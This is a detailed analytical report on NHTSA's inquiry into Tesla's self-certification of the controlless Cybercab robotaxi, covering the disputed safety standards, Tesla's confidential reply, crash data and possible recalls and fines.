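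Under the exception in FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 30122*, a business may disable a device if it reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle in that condition, other than for testing or a similar purpose during maintenance or repair. That would cover a mechanic who disconnects the brakes to work on them, but not a taxi with paying passengers.

Tesla has several possible replies:

**The taxis never had the controls.** Tesla might have attached pedals only to a few test cars, in which case it would have removed nothing from the taxis. But each car must comply, and a pedal on a test car does not give the taxi a foot control. This argument works better for performance tests. If the brakes are identical, a test car with a pedal can provide good evidence of how quickly the taxi stops.

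**Tesla may have removed the controls before it put the cars into service.** The make-inoperative rule might then not matter, but the cars would have entered commerce without a foot control, which risks breaking section 30112. If Tesla instead removed the pedal after the cars entered commerce, it would risk breaking the make-inoperative rule.

**Tesla could argue that removing a control does not make it inoperative**, because the pedal still works and a technician can plug it back in. The section does not define "make inoperative", but it lets the Secretary of Transportation define the term by regulation and exempt people from the rule. A generous definition could make the argument work, though in ordinary English a brake pedal stored in a depot is inoperative for a car on the road.

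Tesla would have a better case if it stowed the controls inside each car. Smith has argued, for reasons unrelated to certification, that firefighters and other emergency crews should be able to use manual controls to drive an automated vehicle directly, with suitable safeguards. A pedal kept in the car for that purpose would look more like part of the vehicle and less like test equipment, although nobody could press it until it was attached.

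**Tesla could argue that the standard never applied.** The make-inoperative rule protects only equipment installed to comply with an applicable standard. If the foot-control provision does not apply to the Cybercab, the rule does not stop Tesla from removing the pedal. But then the pedal contributed nothing to the certification, which depends instead on the argument that the provision does not apply.

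### Other equipment that might do the job

For several provisions, Tesla may need neither argument, because the Cybercab's touchscreen could meet the requirements by showing the selected gear, the warning lights and a rearview image. It could also show the warning lights for electronic stability control, the system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. *NHTSA Presses Tesla* (Scott, 2026) reports that the Special Order includes questions about these lights.

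A screen would also protect Tesla against uncertainty over who the driver is. The person in the left seat could see the gear position, and the software would receive the same information electronically. NHTSA told Google it could put warning lights where the left front occupant could see them, though the agency would not call that occupant the driver. Tesla would still have to explain how the software "sees" a light, but it could hardly be accused of leaving the light out.

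Tesla would need to combine arguments to certify the turn signals. It could program the signal to cancel when the front wheels straighten, which NHTSA accepted in 2016 as consistent with its intention. It could also add a cancel button to the touchscreen, providing the manual control that Google's car lacked. Google had worried that a passenger might interfere with the signal, but that risk seems worth accepting to meet the rule. The public does not know whether the Cybercab has such a button. If it does, the only remaining mismatch is that the provision refers to a steering wheel.

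The mirror requirement is harder to meet with a substitute. A camera is not a mirror, and NHTSA has refused even a curved mirror where the standard requires a flat one. Tesla could have permanently fitted two small flat mirrors at little cost, so it is surprising that the company apparently chose to defend leaving them out.

The best argument therefore differs from one provision to the next:

| Provision | Tesla's best argument | Main weakness |
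|---|---|---|
| No. 101: warning lights | The touchscreen shows them | NHTSA has not accepted a rider as the driver |
| No. 102: gear display | The touchscreen shows the gear | Little, if the screen does show it |
| No. 108: turn signal | Software cancels it, with a button as the manual control | The text refers to a steering wheel, and the car may have no button |
| No. 111: mirrors | The software is the driver and has cameras | NHTSA recorded Zoox's missing mirrors as an apparent violation |
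| No. 111: rearview image | The touchscreen shows it | The car may not show riders an image |
| No. 126: stability control tests | A temporary steering wheel serves as test equipment | Tesla must show that the results hold for a car without one |
| No. 135: stopping distance | A temporary pedal serves as test equipment | Tesla must show that the results hold for a car without one |
| No. 135: foot control | The car had a removable pedal | Removing it creates a separate violation or leaves the car non-compliant |

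Temporary controls could help with the stability control tests without replacing required equipment. The tests measure the angle of the steering wheel, and NHTSA agreed in 2016 that Google could not certify a car without a steering wheel to those provisions. Tesla could plug in a wheel and run the published test on the same chassis. The wheel would be a measuring tool, so removing it afterwards would be much easier to justify than removing a brake pedal that the standard requires.

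### The brake pedal under each argument

Suppose that Tesla had to defend the missing brake pedal to NHTSA.

Tesla could first argue that the foot-control provision does not apply because software brakes the car without using feet. NHTSA acknowledged the same fact about Google's car but still held that the car did not comply. It took the same position in 2020 and maintained it against Zoox. Tesla might persuade a court that the agency has been wrong, but the provision's wording offers little support for that argument.

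Tesla could next argue that the Cybercab had a foot control when the company certified it, which would satisfy the wording while the pedal was attached. Tesla would then have to explain why the car could carry passengers without the pedal, and each answer it could give has a serious gap. It would also have admitted that the pedal was there to meet an applicable standard, one of the things NHTSA would need to show under the make-inoperative rule. For this provision, the temporary-controls argument fits the text better than the inapplicability argument but would leave Tesla in a worse position if it failed.

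Tesla's last possible argument is that some other equipment in the car counts as a foot control. The touchscreen, the stop buttons and the electric actuators at the wheels do not qualify, because people do not operate them with their feet. A small switch in the footwell might qualify if pressing it applied the service brakes and the car could pass the braking tests with it. NHTSA wrote only that the cars lack permanent "conventional" controls, which does not rule out an unconventional one. There is no public evidence that the Cybercab has such a switch. If it does, Tesla would have a better argument about the brake pedal than either of the other two.

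## What did Tesla answer, and what has followed?

Tesla has answered NHTSA's questions, but the public cannot read the reply because the company claimed all of it as confidential. Tesla has also kept adding cars, opened Cybercab service in a second city and started taking private orders.

### The extension

The original order required Tesla to answer by 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, until 25 November, and NHTSA extended the deadline to 30 October. Rivers describes this as splitting the difference, which is about right, since the agency granted 30 of the 56 days.

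Press reports give no reason for Tesla's request or for NHTSA's decision, but Tesla did give reasons in an earlier case. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's Full Self-Driving software, covering about 2.88 million cars, after linking the software to 58 incidents. Tesla had until 19 January to answer the agency's questions. It asked for five more weeks for part of its answer because the holidays had taken up about two weeks and it was handling other requests at the same time, according to an NHTSA memo (2026). The agency agreed within three days. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla asked for more time again on 19 February and that NHTSA agreed the next day.

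By that standard, one 30-day extension is unremarkable. It gave Tesla 50 days in total, slightly less than the two months NHTSA allowed Zoox for a similar list of questions in 2022. The agency was a little stricter than in January, when it granted the date Tesla asked for. It may have wanted these answers sooner, or it may just have thought eight weeks was too much to add to the original 20 days. The extra month mattered more than it would have for Zoox, because Tesla was adding cars so quickly.

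### A reply that nobody outside can read

Tesla's public response reads, in full, "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." This shows that Tesla replied, but not whether it answered all 21 requests, whether it relied on removable controls, or what it wrote about the brake pedal. According to the headline of Rivers' article, Tesla swears that the Cybercab meets the standards. Tesla presumably defended its certificate, and NHTSA required an oath, but the public response includes neither a defense nor an oath.

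NHTSA's staff can read everything Tesla sent, so the claim of confidentiality need not slow the inquiry. But it keeps the material from safety groups, rival manufacturers, reporters and anyone thinking of buying the car. Three weeks after the deadline, The Daily Car News' *Tesla expands driverless Cybercab service to Dallas, its second city* (2026) reported that Tesla had still not explained how the car meets the federal standards.

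Zoox was more open in 2022, when it let the public read its general argument. Tesla may be withholding its own because a sound legal theory for selling cars without pedals and without an exemption would be very valuable to competitors. Its silence therefore doesn't mean that its argument is weak, but outsiders can't assume the argument is good without seeing it.

### How a confidentiality claim works

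The Freedom of Information Act generally requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, with nine exemptions. The fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else. NHTSA's procedure for handling claims of confidentiality is in 49 CFR Part 512.

To request confidential treatment under Part 512, a company must send NHTSA the complete document and a public version that omits only the parts it claims are confidential. It must describe the information, explain why it qualifies for protection and say how long the protection should last. Someone at the company must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have asked the responsible staff whether the information has ever been released outside the company.

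NHTSA's chief counsel, whose office also sent Tesla the questions, then decides whether to accept the confidentiality claim. Until that decision, the agency treats the material as confidential, so the one-sentence public file doesn't mean that NHTSA has accepted Tesla's claim. No ruling had been reported by early December.

Part 512 lists several grounds for protection, including that the information is a trade secret or that releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court made such claims easier in 2019, when it held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that commercial information can count as confidential, without proof of substantial competitive harm, if its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. In 2016, Congress had made withholding somewhat harder by allowing it only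 if an agency could reasonably foresee that releasing the record would harm an interest the exemption protects.

Under these rules, Tesla has a strong claim to confidentiality for some of its answers and hardly any for others. Carmakers normally keep brake test data and engineering drawings private, along with expansion plans, which NHTSA asked for in its second request. But the agency also asked for a photograph of the certification label, which is on every Cybercab; the places where the cars operate commercially, which Tesla advertises; and whether the car has an inside mirror, which any passenger can see.

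It is less clear whether Tesla's legal reasoning can be kept confidential. A list of the standards that a company thinks don't apply to its car is not an engineering secret, and if Tesla's reading of the law is correct, it is just what the law means. Tesla could reply that the reasoning can't be separated from the car's design, or that it cost money to develop and would help a competitor. Zoox's redactions suggest that companies think such material can be protected.

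A claim that an entire document is confidential is therefore hard to defend line by line, and the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release any parts they can reasonably separate from the protected ones. If NHTSA rejected any part of the claim, it would have to give Tesla its reasons, and Tesla could ask it to reconsider or sue to stop the release. Such cases go back to another carmaker, Chrysler, whose dispute over government disclosure reached the Supreme Court in 1979.

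Anyone can press NHTSA for a decision by requesting Tesla's reply under the Freedom of Information Act. The chief counsel then normally has 20 working days to rule, but can extend that period. Without a request, Part 512 requires only a ruling within a reasonable time. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue, and a judge can read the disputed pages in private.

A request made now might still fail under another exemption, which lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings. NHTSA could rely on it while the inquiry is open, so a requester may have a better chance after the case closes.

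Parts of the answer could also become public without a request. The Safety Act allows NHTSA to disclose confidential information when it is relevant to a proceeding under the Act, or when the agency decides the public needs it for safety. Documents also leak or come out through other governments, as NHTSA's inspection report on Zoox did.

### The share price

Tesla's shares fell about 6% on 4 September, the day NHTSA announced the inquiry. Stan, citing CNBC, blames both the investigation and a Tesla update on the Cybercab that "landed badly". Investors learned of both at about the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the inquiry alone.

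Tesla's shares slipped again on 15 September, by roughly 1%, when the order to the company became public, according to Scott. This drop is a somewhat better test of how investors viewed the inquiry, because the order was the new information about the car that day. The order was also worse news in some respects, since it revealed that NHTSA was asking about removable controls and the make-inoperative rule. The small drop suggests that disappointment with the update explains a good part of the earlier drop. This is weak evidence, though, because Tesla's shares often move by 1% for no obvious reason, and investors who already knew about the inquiry may have expected such an order.

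### A larger fleet and a second city

Tesla has added Cybercabs less gradually than it told NHTSA it would. By the end of November, 1,107 were registered in Texas, nearly 25 times as many as at the launch and more than NHTSA's September estimate for the whole inquiry. Any total Tesla gave the agency is confidential.

Tesla has been slower to add cities. On its 21 October earnings call, the company said it aimed to introduce the Cybercab in Dallas in November. Tesla was already carrying passengers there in Model Ys, although EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) describes the target as one for robotaxi service in Dallas. Tesla met the target, and Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reported on 19 November that riders there could now get one.

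Austin and Dallas were then the only cities with Cybercabs. Tesla used the Model Y in Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami, and cars with human supervisors in the San Francisco Bay Area because of California's rules. Kothari attributes the concentration in Texas and Florida to lighter state regulation, which helps explain where Tesla runs robotaxis but not why the Florida cities still had only the Model Y. The federal standards are the same in every state, so bringing Cybercabs to any new city depends on the same disputed certificate.

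Musk has said that he eventually wants two million Cybercabs in the United States. Kothari is sceptical of the figure because Tesla has a record of missing its own forecasts. Texas registrations at the end of November were less than 0.1% of that number.

### Sales to private owners

On the October call, Lars Moravy also said that Tesla aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026, to learn how handovers and private ownership would work. He did not give a number or a price. Musk added that Tesla would keep most Cybercabs for its own service.

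Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objected that owners would not be able to use the car at all. A person can still drive a conventional Tesla if its self-driving software is unavailable, but a Cybercab has no controls for manual driving.

Tesla opened orders on 13 November, to selected customers only. Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, reported that buyers had to pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and take the $299-a-month subscription, with the first month included in the car's price. Together, the car and the subscription would cost about $33,300 in the first year. Musk thinks the monthly fee is too high, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*.

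By early December, Tesla had taken orders, but there were no reports that it had delivered a car. The software for private owners was still unfinished, which gives Dow's complaint some support. A few deliveries before the new year would still meet Moravy's target. Tesla expects some customers' cars to join its taxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027, according to 观点新媒体's *特斯拉高管：Cybercab下月在达拉斯推出 年底前拟交付客户* (2026), a Chinese report on the October call.

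The open inquiry does not stop Tesla from selling the car. If NHTSA later found a violation, Tesla could not simply call privately owned cars back to a depot, as it can with its own taxis.

### The state of the inquiry in early December

AQ26002 was still open in early December 2026. The latest publicly reported step was Tesla's reply, which Rivers described on 6 November. NHTSA had not announced a finding on whether the Cybercab complies with the standards.

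The agency has taken one other step that concerns the Cybercab, in a separate case. On 23 September, it received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) shows that the agency opened a file on 9 October, covering both the Model Y and the Cybercab, to decide whether to grant the petition. The file lists four incident reports and no crashes or injuries. The Safety Act gives the agency 120 days to decide, until about 21 January 2027. The allegation concerns how the software drives, so the decision will not settle whether the Cybercab needs a brake pedal.

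Five weeks have passed without news since Tesla's deadline, but this is little indication of what NHTSA thinks of the reply. Zoox answered its own order on 7 November 2022, and the agency opened an Audit Query almost four months later. The same interval in Tesla's case would end in late February 2027.

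## Does meeting the standards show that the car drives safely?

Meeting the federal standards would show that the Cybercab has adequate brakes, lights and window glass and protects its passengers in a crash. A car that meets them could still run red lights, because no federal standard tests how well software drives. NHTSA deals with bad driving through crash reports, defect investigations and recalls, mostly after the cars are on the road.

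### What the standards leave out

In the stopping tests in Standard No. 135, a tester decides when to brake, but on the street the Cybercab's software does. A car with excellent brakes can still hit a pedestrian if its software doesn't recognise the person in time. When NHTSA proposed changing the brake standard in June, it acknowledged that the changes did not address "whether the vehicle's brakes are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario", as Sidley notes.

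For decades, the standards did not need to cover driving skill because states test and license human drivers. Nobody examines the Cybercab's software in the same way except in states that set their own requirements, such as California, which requires testing in stages.

Waymo's robotaxis show that a car can have the required controls and still drive badly. They have steering wheels and pedals, so Waymo has not needed an exemption like Zoox's, according to TTNews. But NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2025 because some had failed to slow or stop fully for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). Waymo changed its software, but reports of cars illegally passing stopped buses continued. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November that an NHTSA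 investigation covering nearly 2,900 vehicles was examining whether the fix had worked.

Conversely, a Cybercab that never hurt anyone could still violate the brake standard for want of a pedal.

### How NHTSA oversees driving

Under the Safety Act, a manufacturer must recall a vehicle with a safety defect, even if the vehicle meets every standard. NHTSA treats an automated driving system as "motor vehicle equipment" under the Act, so a tendency to drive past school buses can be a defect, just as a cracked axle can.

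The agency's main source of information about such defects is its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes that occur while an automated system is engaged or within 30 seconds after it disengages. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, or injures or strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If an ADS was driving, the company must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing.

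Cars with an ADS have a second, lower threshold for reporting crashes. The company must include a crash with property damage in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the car crashed on its own, or if it hit something rather than being hit. This requirement doesn't apply to Level 2 cars, in which a person supervises the software, so their minor crashes don't appear in the data.

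Companies also don't have to report near misses, or traffic violations that cause no crash. NHTSA decided in May that requiring reports of near misses would burden companies too much, and said it also relies on complaints and the press. In June 2025, for example, it contacted Tesla about online videos of the company's first robotaxis. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025), Tesla claimed that its answers about the safety of the service were confidential. It later made the same claim about its answers on the Cybercab.

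Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* gives an example of what the crash reports can leave out. Clarkson, a British broadcaster, wrote in a newspaper column that a Cybercab he took in Texas ran red lights, braked hard for obstacles that weren't there and kept going when it reached his destination. One passenger's account doesn't show how often this happens. But if it is right, the General Order did not require Tesla to report any of it, because the car hit nothing.

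### Crashes on file

Tesla's robotaxis had 43 recorded crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. Nineteen happened with a safety monitor in the car and 24 without one. There were three crashes a month without a monitor from May to July 2026, nine in August and six in September.

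Motorhead does not break the crashes down by model. The Cybercab entered service on 3 September, so the 18 driverless crashes up to the end of August presumably almost all involved Model Ys. The six in September could have involved either model.

| Cars | Crashes on file | Known mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Model Y robotaxis with a safety monitor | 19 | About 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, when 14 of the crashes were on file |
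| Driverless robotaxis, both models | 24 | Nearly 2 million miles through September 2026 |
| Driverless Cybercabs, probably also counted in the row above | 4 | Not public |
| Cybercabs with a test driver | 4 | Not public |

The Cybercab figures come from *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). All four driverless crashes happened in Austin, with the Cybercab travelling at no more than 5 mph (AutoSpies, *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes*, 2026). The minor incidents Loynds lists include hitting a pothole, driving off a kerb at 3 mph after crossing a pavement, and being struck by other cars.

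The other four Cybercabs had steering wheels, brake pedals and a test driver using Tesla's driver-assistance software. In the fastest crash, a Cybercab hit a car at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. These crashes are weak evidence of how the taxis drive, because a person was supervising and the cars were going faster. The two groups of four also can't be compared, because Tesla has to report a driverless car's scrape against a pole but not a supervised car's.

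Accounts of the injuries differ. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno, says both Cybercab crashes with reported injuries happened during higher-speed tests with a driver aboard. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that led to a minor injury and a hospital visit, but does not make clear whether anyone was supervising the car.

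Some of the robotaxi crashes happened while a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported one such collision in July, involving a Model Y. Motorhead counts five such crashes in all, three of them since Tesla began removing its safety monitors in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the employee took over.

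Loynds writes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that goes well produces no crash report. So the five cases show that remote driving can go wrong, but not how often. They also show that the software sometimes needs a human to drive for it. That doesn't rule out Tesla's Level 4 description, because even a Level 4 car may need someone to move it after it has stopped safely.

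### Comparisons with human drivers

The driverless fleet had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 56,000 miles to one in 130,000. A separate crash rate for the Cybercab can't be calculated because Tesla has not published the car's mileage.

How the robotaxis compare with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark used. Fortune (2026) earlier calculated that they crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on their first 14 crashes, all with safety monitors aboard, and an estimated 800,000 miles of driving. Tesla says that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean the robotaxis crashed about four times as often. Fortune also cited an NHTSA estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles, which would mean they crashed more than eight times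 as often. By the same two benchmarks, the more recent driverless fleet would have crashed roughly three or six times as often as human drivers.

Neither benchmark is a fair comparison. Robotaxi companies must report minor collisions that ordinary drivers might never report, and some of the crashes on Tesla's list were other drivers' fault. Tesla's robotaxis also do much of their driving on city streets, while the national averages include a lot of highway driving. These differences probably make the robotaxis look worse than they are, but nobody can tell from the public data whether correcting for them would close the gap.

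Tesla's own comparisons are no more reliable. They cover only the supervised software in customers' cars. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised them in a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Citing a Reuters investigation, the senators wrote that Tesla had compared crashes in which its cars' air bags went off with a broader national category, crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. They wrote that it had also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older. Both choices make Tesla's cars look safer. Even an accurate figure for supervised cars would not show how the software performs without a driver ready to correct it.

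The senators also complained that Tesla regularly withheld details of its crashes as confidential. That has changed at least in part, because Motorhead was able to use Tesla's own accounts to describe the crashes involving remote driving.

### Comparisons with Waymo

Waymo and Zoox have together filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, over sixty times Tesla's robotaxi total. The gap doesn't show that Tesla's cars are safer, because Waymo has run a far larger service for longer, and before June 2025 companies had to report more minor crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the agency has not adjusted the counts for mileage, because it does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. One crash can also appear in several reports.

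In a comparison that does not depend on mileage, Motorhead notes that none of the reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote employee driving the car when it crashed. This suggests that the two companies rely less on remote driving than Tesla does, although it does not prove that they never use it.

NHTSA describes the General Order as "an early-warning mechanism" and says it did not design the order to compare companies. The order works reasonably well for the limited purpose of early warning, since a cluster of similar crashes can prompt an investigation regardless of how many miles the cars have driven. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reports essential to oversight, and NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

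### The school-zone petition

The only federal file on how the Cybercab drives is DP26010, a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA received it on 23 September and opened it for evaluation on 9 October.

There is little evidence so far. NHTSA (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, injuries or deaths. Three of the four are social media reports that came with the petition. The fourth is a complaint to the agency, which may be the petition itself, because NHTSA filed the petition under a complaint number. To judge the videos, investigators would need to know how fast each car was going, whether the school-zone limit was in force and whether the software was driving. They could probably get most of that from Tesla's vehicle records.

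NHTSA estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles, the same number it gave for Cybercabs alone in the certification inquiry. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that the agency was counting registered cars, many of which were not yet carrying passengers. He also notes that videos from Tesla's first robotaxi rides in June 2025 showed cars speeding, so the allegation is not entirely new.

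NHTSA had not announced by early December whether it would grant the petition. If it does, it will open a formal defect investigation, which could lead to a recall. NHTSA can pursue a defect case before anyone is injured, because the Safety Act covers unreasonable risk, and speeding past a school clearly creates such a risk.

### Should cars without controls wait for a driving standard?

NHTSA says it is developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, but as of June it had not proposed any. Jonathan Morrison, its head, expects the first ones by January 2029. They will be hard to write because a driving test has to sample from an enormous range of situations, unlike a brake test, which can be the same every time. A manufacturer could also train its software to handle the situations in the test. The agency could instead set a maximum crash rate, but it would need mileage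 figures that it does not currently collect.

The Cybercab has stop buttons, but no federal standard specifies how quickly the car must respond to them. In a footnote to its brake proposal, NHTSA took no position on how a passenger should be able to tell an automated car to stop, or how the car should respond. For now, it plans to handle problems with either as possible defects.

The best argument for allowing these cars now is that a steering wheel does little for safety when nobody is sitting behind it. Tesla and Waymo already run driverless cars with ordinary controls, and the same software would make the same mistakes in either kind of car. Banning only the cars without controls would therefore leave most of the danger. Keeping the controls could also create a new danger, because a passenger might press the brake pedal by accident. Morrison argues that "balancing innovation with safety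 oversight" will keep the United States ahead in the technology.

The argument is weaker after something has gone wrong. A police officer can get into a stopped Model Y and drive it out of the way, but can't drive a Cybercab without controls.

Opponents also doubt that NHTSA can catch bad driving early enough. The agency was still investigating Waymo's school-bus problem about a year after opening the case, and Waymo's fleet stayed on the road throughout. Markey and Blumenthal argue that the push for more automated vehicles depends heavily on the claim that they are safer than human drivers, and that the agency lacks the data to check this claim. They want companies to report mileage, fleet size and incidents that don't involve a crash, such as traffic violations and sudden stops. NHTSA could require these reports long before it finishes a driving standard.

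NHTSA already requires some extra reporting from Zoox as a condition of the company's exemption. Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, so it has no such conditions, although NHTSA has no more proof that Tesla's software drives well than it has for Zoox's.

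## What can the regulator do if the certification was wrong?

If NHTSA concludes that Tesla was wrong to certify the Cybercab, the agency could settle, order a recall, seek a fine, have the government ask a court to stop sales, or combine some of these. The cars would not have to leave the road immediately, because the agency would first have to choose a response.

### Ending the case without a ruling

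The mildest outcome is that NHTSA closes AQ26002 and takes no action. That alone would not establish that the Cybercab complies. The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* allows the agency to decide that a vehicle breaks a standard after testing, inspection, research "or otherwise", so it could return to the question later without an open inquiry. But if Tesla could keep building unlimited numbers of taxis without pedals, few other manufacturers would apply for an exemption that allows 2,500 a year.

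NHTSA could also negotiate, as it did with Zoox. Tesla might agree to put mirrors in new cars, file regular reports and pay money. But NHTSA can't easily use a settlement to permit further sales of a car that breaks a standard. Section 30112 lists the exceptions to the ban on such sales, and a private agreement with the agency is not among them. A settlement that left the Cybercab without a pedal would therefore probably need to come with an exemption, as Zoox's did.

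Tesla could ask for that exemption, and since July NHTSA has been able to include cars already built. However, under section 30118, a manufacturer that "decides in good faith" that its vehicle does not comply must notify NHTSA and the owners, which is the first step of a recall. An application that names the standards a car fails comes close to such a decision. Zoox avoided this problem in its first request by maintaining that its certification had been reasonable, and Tesla would presumably try the same wording.

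### How a recall would work

If Tesla resisted a recall, NHTSA would first have to make an initial decision that the Cybercab does not comply. It would then have to notify Tesla immediately, give the company the information behind the decision and publish a notice in the Federal Register. Anyone interested could see that information, subject to the Act's confidentiality rules, so the public might then learn for the first time how Tesla justified the missing pedal.

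Tesla could then argue that the car complies. NHTSA would also have to hear anyone else with an interest, including safety groups and rival manufacturers, before it could make a final decision and order Tesla to notify owners and remedy the cars. It never reached a final decision in the Zoox case. Tesla could avoid this procedure by recalling the cars itself, which is how most American recalls start.

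The manufacturer chooses the remedy and pays for it. Under section 30120, Tesla could repair the car, replace it with an identical or "reasonably equivalent" one, or refund the price minus a reasonable allowance for depreciation.

Some repairs would be simple. Tesla could attach a flat mirror to the windshield and another to the left side of the car, and could probably add a gear display or a turn signal button by updating the software. Adding a brake pedal would be much harder. It is possible, since Tesla has fitted pedals to some Cybercabs to collect driving data and the brakes already respond to electrical signals. But Tesla would need a pedal sturdy enough for years of public use, and would have to show that the car passes the braking tests with it and install it in every car.

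Tesla would then own a fleet of taxis in which a passenger could brake hard at highway speed. It could program the car to ignore the pedal while the software is driving, but a pedal that does nothing would hardly count as a foot control for the brakes. The make-inoperative rule would also prevent Tesla from removing the pedals before letting riders in. If NHTSA also insisted that the turn signal cancel when a steering wheel rotates, Tesla would have to add a wheel too, and would probably have to redo its crash certification for a seat with a wheel in front of it.

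An identical Cybercab would have the same fault, so Tesla might offer as a replacement a Model Y, which costs more, or a Cybercab built with driver controls. A refund looks most realistic for the few private buyers. If Tesla promised a repair instead but did not adequately fix a car within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, the law would presume that the repair had taken too long, and Tesla would owe the owner a replacement or refund. NHTSA can extend the 60 days for good cause.

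These recall requirements don't fit the taxis very well, because Tesla owns the cars and would have to notify and refund itself. Section 30120 also bars a rental company from renting out a recalled car until it is remedied. The company has only 24 hours to comply, or 48 if the notice covers more than 5,000 cars in its fleet. Congress had in mind cars that customers rent without a driver. A robotaxi ride is an unusual fit for that description but could arguably count, and Tesla and NHTSA could dispute the point for some time.

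Tesla could also fight a recall order in court. It would not have to provide the remedy while a judge had blocked enforcement of the order. In the meantime, section 30121 would let NHTSA make Tesla send owners a provisional notice saying that the agency had found a violation and that Tesla disputed it, and describing the risk the agency saw.

### Arguing that the violation doesn't matter

A manufacturer that concedes its car breaks a standard can still petition NHTSA to avoid a recall, on the grounds that the violation is "inconsequential to motor vehicle safety". The agency must publish the petition and take comments. If it agrees, it must exempt the manufacturer from notifying owners and remedying the cars. Manufacturers often use this procedure for small faults such as a misprinted label.

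Tesla's basic argument, that a car nobody drives doesn't need equipment for a driver, would fit this procedure better than it fits self-certification, because Tesla could argue about safety alone and not the wording of the brake standard. It would have a good case on the self-cancelling turn signal if the software cancels the signal reliably, and a fair one on mirrors if it could show what its cameras see. On the pedal, opponents could argue that a police officer may need to move a stopped Cybercab, or ask how a passenger would stop the car if the software fails.

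The exemption would free Tesla only from the duties to notify and to remedy. The ban on selling non-compliant cars would still apply, so Tesla could keep its existing taxis as they are but would have no permission to build more. Tesla would also have admitted the violation, which could expose it to a fine.

### The fine for each car

NHTSA can seek civil penalties whether or not it orders a recall. In August 2026, the maximum was $27,874 per violation, according to eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*. Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, but the total for a related series of violations cannot exceed $139,356,994.

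| Cybercabs in violation | Maximum penalty | Per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (NHTSA's estimate in September) | $27.9 million | $27,874 |
| 1,107 (registered in Texas at the end of November) | $30.9 million | $27,874 |
| 5,000 | $139.4 million (the cap) | About $27,871 |
| 2 million (Musk's eventual target) | $139.4 million (the cap) | About $70 |

The fine is severe for a small fleet, at 93% of the Cybercab's $29,990 price per car. But it stops growing at about the 5,000th car in the same series, which Tesla would register in Texas around July 2027 if it kept up November's pace, so it is a weaker deterrent for a company that builds more cars. A court might treat cars that Tesla built after losing the argument as a new series with its own cap, but the regulation does not define "related series".

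The same maximum penalty applies to selling a non-compliant car, issuing a false certificate, failing to carry out a recall and breaking the make-inoperative rule. NHTSA might therefore try to count two violations for each car, one for the certificate and one for putting the car into service. That would double the maximum penalty for 1,000 cars to about $55.7 million, and the total would reach the cap at 2,500 cars.

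The penalty for not answering the Special Order has the same maximum and cap, but it increases each day, regardless of how many cars Tesla has built.

### Did Tesla take reasonable care?

Tesla could be wrong about the standards and still owe no fine. Under section 30112, the ban on selling non-compliant cars does not apply if Tesla proves that it "had no reason to know" of the problem "despite exercising reasonable care". The rule on certificates, in the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance*, sets much the same test of care. The recall sections contain no such defence, so even a careful manufacturer has to fix the cars.

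Tesla can't plead a hidden fault such as a bad batch of parts, because it has always known that its taxis have no permanent pedal. It could claim that it didn't know the law required one. American courts are generally reluctant to excuse mistakes about the law, and it is uncertain how far this defence covers them.

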